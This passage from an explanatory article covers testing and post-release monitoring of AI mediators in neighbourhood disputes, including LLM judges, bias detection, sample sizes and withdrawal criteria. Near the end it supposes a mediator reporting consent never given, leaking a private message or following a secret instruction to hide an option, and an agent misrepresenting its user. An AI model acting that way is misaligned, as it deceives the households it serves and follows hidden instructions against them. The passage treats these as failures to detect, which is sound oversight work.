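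The figures aren't directly comparable. The 91% comes from computer science students, and when Yun and colleagues tested the same kind of judge against experts, the correlation was only 0.37. A human non-expert did no better, at 0.33. That judge's main fault was scoring every topic after every message, including topics nobody was discussing. Yun and colleagues' own judge updates a topic's score only when someone discusses it.

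*From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) uses a more flexible method for online arguments, in which a judge scores the mediator from 1 to 10 against principles written for that conversation. For the heat pump dispute, one principle could require the mediator to state the night worker's reason accurately. A developer should also avoid having a model judge its own work. Blair and Larson, for example, scored some of their group statements with both the model that wrote them and a different one.

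None of the three mediator benchmarks in the table measures whether a mediator treats one party worse than another. Liu and colleagues leave bias between participants to future research, and Yun and colleagues do the same for procedural fairness. Developers could run swap tests on the existing cases, but they should choose cases like the ones their mediator will handle, because mediators in Yun and colleagues' tests closed an average of 41% of the gap in disputes over transactions but only 17% in disputes within organisations.

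### Monitoring after release

A mediator that passes these tests can still go wrong later, because real users differ from test cases and developers update their models. Tessler and colleagues expect such systems to need continuous monitoring and human intervention.

Monitoring requires someone to read private conversations, so the operator should ask permission before the first session and let people refuse without losing access to the mediator. Each household should be able to see its own chat and everything the program wrote about it. An independent auditor should see all five chats with the names removed. The company that manages the building should see only totals from many buildings. Households that distrust the mediator may be the most likely to refuse, so the operator should publish how many refuse.

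Participants can do some of the monitoring themselves. Each week, *Habermolt* emails each user the action by their AI agent that a model rates most likely to have misrepresented them. But the model compares actions with the agent's stored notes, so it could miss a mistake in the notes.

Small biases take a lot of data to detect. Parisi and colleagues used this formula for the number of groups they needed:

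*G* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the average difference between two conditions, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. The value of *z*₁ depends on the acceptable rate of false alarms, and *z*₂ on how likely the test should be to catch a real effect. With the usual choices of 5% and 80%, the top of the formula is about 7.85. A *d* of 0.2 then requires 197 groups and a *d* of 0.1 requires 785, so detecting a bias half as large takes about four times as many groups. Parisi and colleagues used stricter limits because they made several comparisons. By their formula they needed 86 and 264 groups, but after dropouts they had 68 and 225, so they could have missed a small effect on agreement.

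The formula assumes that each group experiences both conditions, which is easy to arrange when the operator replays saved disputes, but a real dispute happens only once. Suppose the majority would otherwise win half of all disputes, and a mediator tips one dispute in 50 towards it. To detect this reliably, the operator would have to compare about 9,800 disputes that used the mediator with 9,800 that didn't. Few services will have that many, so most will have to look for small biases mainly through replays. Bias against a small group takes even longer to find. If one dispute in 20 involves a speaker of a particular dialect, collecting 785 such disputes means handling 15,700.

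Frequent checks also cause false alarms. If an operator tests a fair mediator every month, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. After a worrying result, the operator should therefore repeat the test on new disputes before drawing a conclusion, and have a human check the mediator's drafts in the meantime.

Before release, the operator should decide which findings would make it withdraw the mediator, so that it doesn't set the standard while trying to excuse a bad result. One confirmed case should be enough if the mediator reports consent that a household never gave, reveals a private message or follows a secret instruction to hide an option. For statistical bias, the operator could test how often drafts include an objection when only the objector's name changes, and set a limit such as a difference of two percentage points. It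 would withdraw the mediator if a second test confirmed a larger difference. A new version of the model should pass all the tests again before it handles a dispute. Someone outside the company selling the mediator should have the power to stop its use.

Withdrawing the mediator doesn't help households that have already signed an agreement. The operator should keep a record of which version handled each dispute, tell the people affected and offer them a human review. The heat pump may already be under the fifth household's window by then, but the neighbours could still agree to insulate it or switch it off in the mornings.
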